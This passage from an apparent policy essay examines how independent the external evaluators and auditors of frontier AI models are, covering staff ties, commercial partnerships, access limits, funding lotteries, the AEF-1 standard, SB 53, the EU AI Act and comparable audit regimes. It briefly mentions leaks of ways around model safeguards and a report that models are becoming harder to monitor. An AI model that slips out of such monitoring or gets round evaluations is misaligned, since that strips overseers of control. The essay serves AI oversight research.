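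Security concerns are another reason to prefer insiders as evaluators. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, warn that outside evaluators with deep access could leak trade secrets or ways around a model's safeguards. Those who work for several companies might also unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. The researchers consider these problems manageable with measures that other industries already use, such as temporary accounts, records of every file opened, and on-site document rooms.

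Too little access is also a problem, because an outsider who can only send prompts and read replies may miss a dangerous ability that more time or access to the model's internal workings would reveal. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research and the UK's AISI had less than a week to examine Claude Sonnet 4.5. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that testing only the finished model comes too late for some dangers, because a model can cause harm inside the company long before its release. Apollo wants to be an embedded evaluator and would benefit if companies accepted this argument, but its point about timing is still correct.

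### Outsiders have interests too

An evaluator can lose its independence without receiving any money. In September, before Anthropic announced its terms, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR had too few staff, no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke, and too many personal connections. Gyges quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges points out that a financial auditor who had lived with or dated the people being audited would normally have to step aside.

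The October terms removed Anthropic's veto but not these ties. The ties probably matter most in borderline cases, where an evaluator has to decide whether a friend's explanation is good enough. They are hard to avoid in a small field, because most of the people who understand these models well enough to judge them have trained and worked together. METR at least discloses the ties, but the coin experiments give reason to doubt that readers will discount for them correctly.

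An evaluator may also be the developer's commercial partner. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic announced that the consulting firm's AI business would test models and safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. Accenture also makes money by helping businesses adopt AI, and in December 2025 the two companies had formed a joint business group to sell services built on Claude. Anthropic's criteria rule out evaluators that hold its shares or depend on it. Accenture may be too large to depend on Anthropic, but it has a commercial reason to want customers to trust Claude. US rules forbid financial auditors from entering such business relationships with the companies they audit.

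Evaluators may also have a stake in finding danger. An alarming report attracts attention and perhaps donations. Apollo Research sells a monitoring product, and more companies will want it if they believe their AI agents need watching. A company being evaluated could fairly object to an evaluator with such a stake, just as the public can object to one that hopes for another contract.

In May, October and November 2026, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk under review was low, but each time it criticised the evidence or disputed a threshold. These verdicts don't show a strong lean in either direction, but they are only weak evidence of neutrality, because a wish to raise the alarm and a wish to keep its access could partly cancel out. A better test would give the same private material to two evaluators with opposite expectations, have each reach a conclusion without seeing the other's,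 and then compare the two.

Government institutes avoid some of these conflicts. Taxpayers fund AISI, so it needs neither donations nor customers, and it has published unwelcome findings, such as its December report that leading models are becoming harder to monitor. But it has depended on voluntary cooperation for early access to models. Governments also have their own interests. In 2025 the UK signed an agreement with Anthropic to explore using AI in public services, and a government that wants a company's investment and expertise may prefer to avoid a public quarrel with it.

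### Standards, funding and law

The most detailed proposal, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), recommends that auditors examine whole companies as well as single models. Its four AI Assurance Levels show how much an audit takes on trust. Level 1 corresponds to the best current practice and relies heavily on information from the company. Level 2, which the paper recommends as the next goal for leading developers, requires more private access and less reliance on the company's statements. At level 4, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company. Nobody can yet carry out an audit at level 3 or 4.

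To protect auditors' independence, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial relationships and use standard contracts, so that a company can't shop around for a lenient auditor. They also propose waiting periods for people who move between companies and auditors, and a body to oversee the auditors, like the one that supervises accountants in the United States. Several of the paper's many authors work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would probably gain business if companies adopted its proposals.

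The paper calls for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies. A version of the Gujarat system could do this. Developers would pay into a common fund in proportion to their spending on computing. The fund would choose a qualified evaluator by lottery, pay it a fixed fee, and send a second evaluator to repeat part of the work. The main obstacle is that few organisations are qualified. A lottery among four groups whose staff know each other would make an evaluator's fee depend less on its verdict, but it would do little about the opinions they share. Companies would also have to give up the right to pick their evaluators, and OpenAI's approval of Transluce's staff suggests they would resist.

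AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations, including enough technical access for the evaluator to do the assessment. Transluce will use the standard to document the conditions of its work at OpenAI. Like an audit card, such a record helps readers judge a report, but it doesn't oblige the company to offer better conditions.

Legal requirements for outside evaluation vary. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to state how far they used outside evaluators but sets no standard for those evaluators' independence. The EU's Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, calls for "appropriate" access for external evaluators. Charnock and colleagues point out that the code doesn't define "appropriate" and suggest three levels of access, from sending prompts to full access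 to the model's internals. The Act itself goes further than the code in letting the European Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate a general-purpose model and demand access for them.

Some other technology audits have stricter independence rules. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, the largest online platforms must be audited every year by a firm that hasn't sold them related services in the previous 12 months. The firm can't audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row or accept a fee that depends on the result. The platform still chooses and pays its auditor, as the factories in Gujarat once did.

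New York City has required independent audits of certain hiring software since 2023. Nobody who helped develop the software or has a financial interest in the employer or the vendor can do the audit. In a 2024 study, Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found that only 18 had posted an audit. The rest had not necessarily broken the law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether it covers their software.
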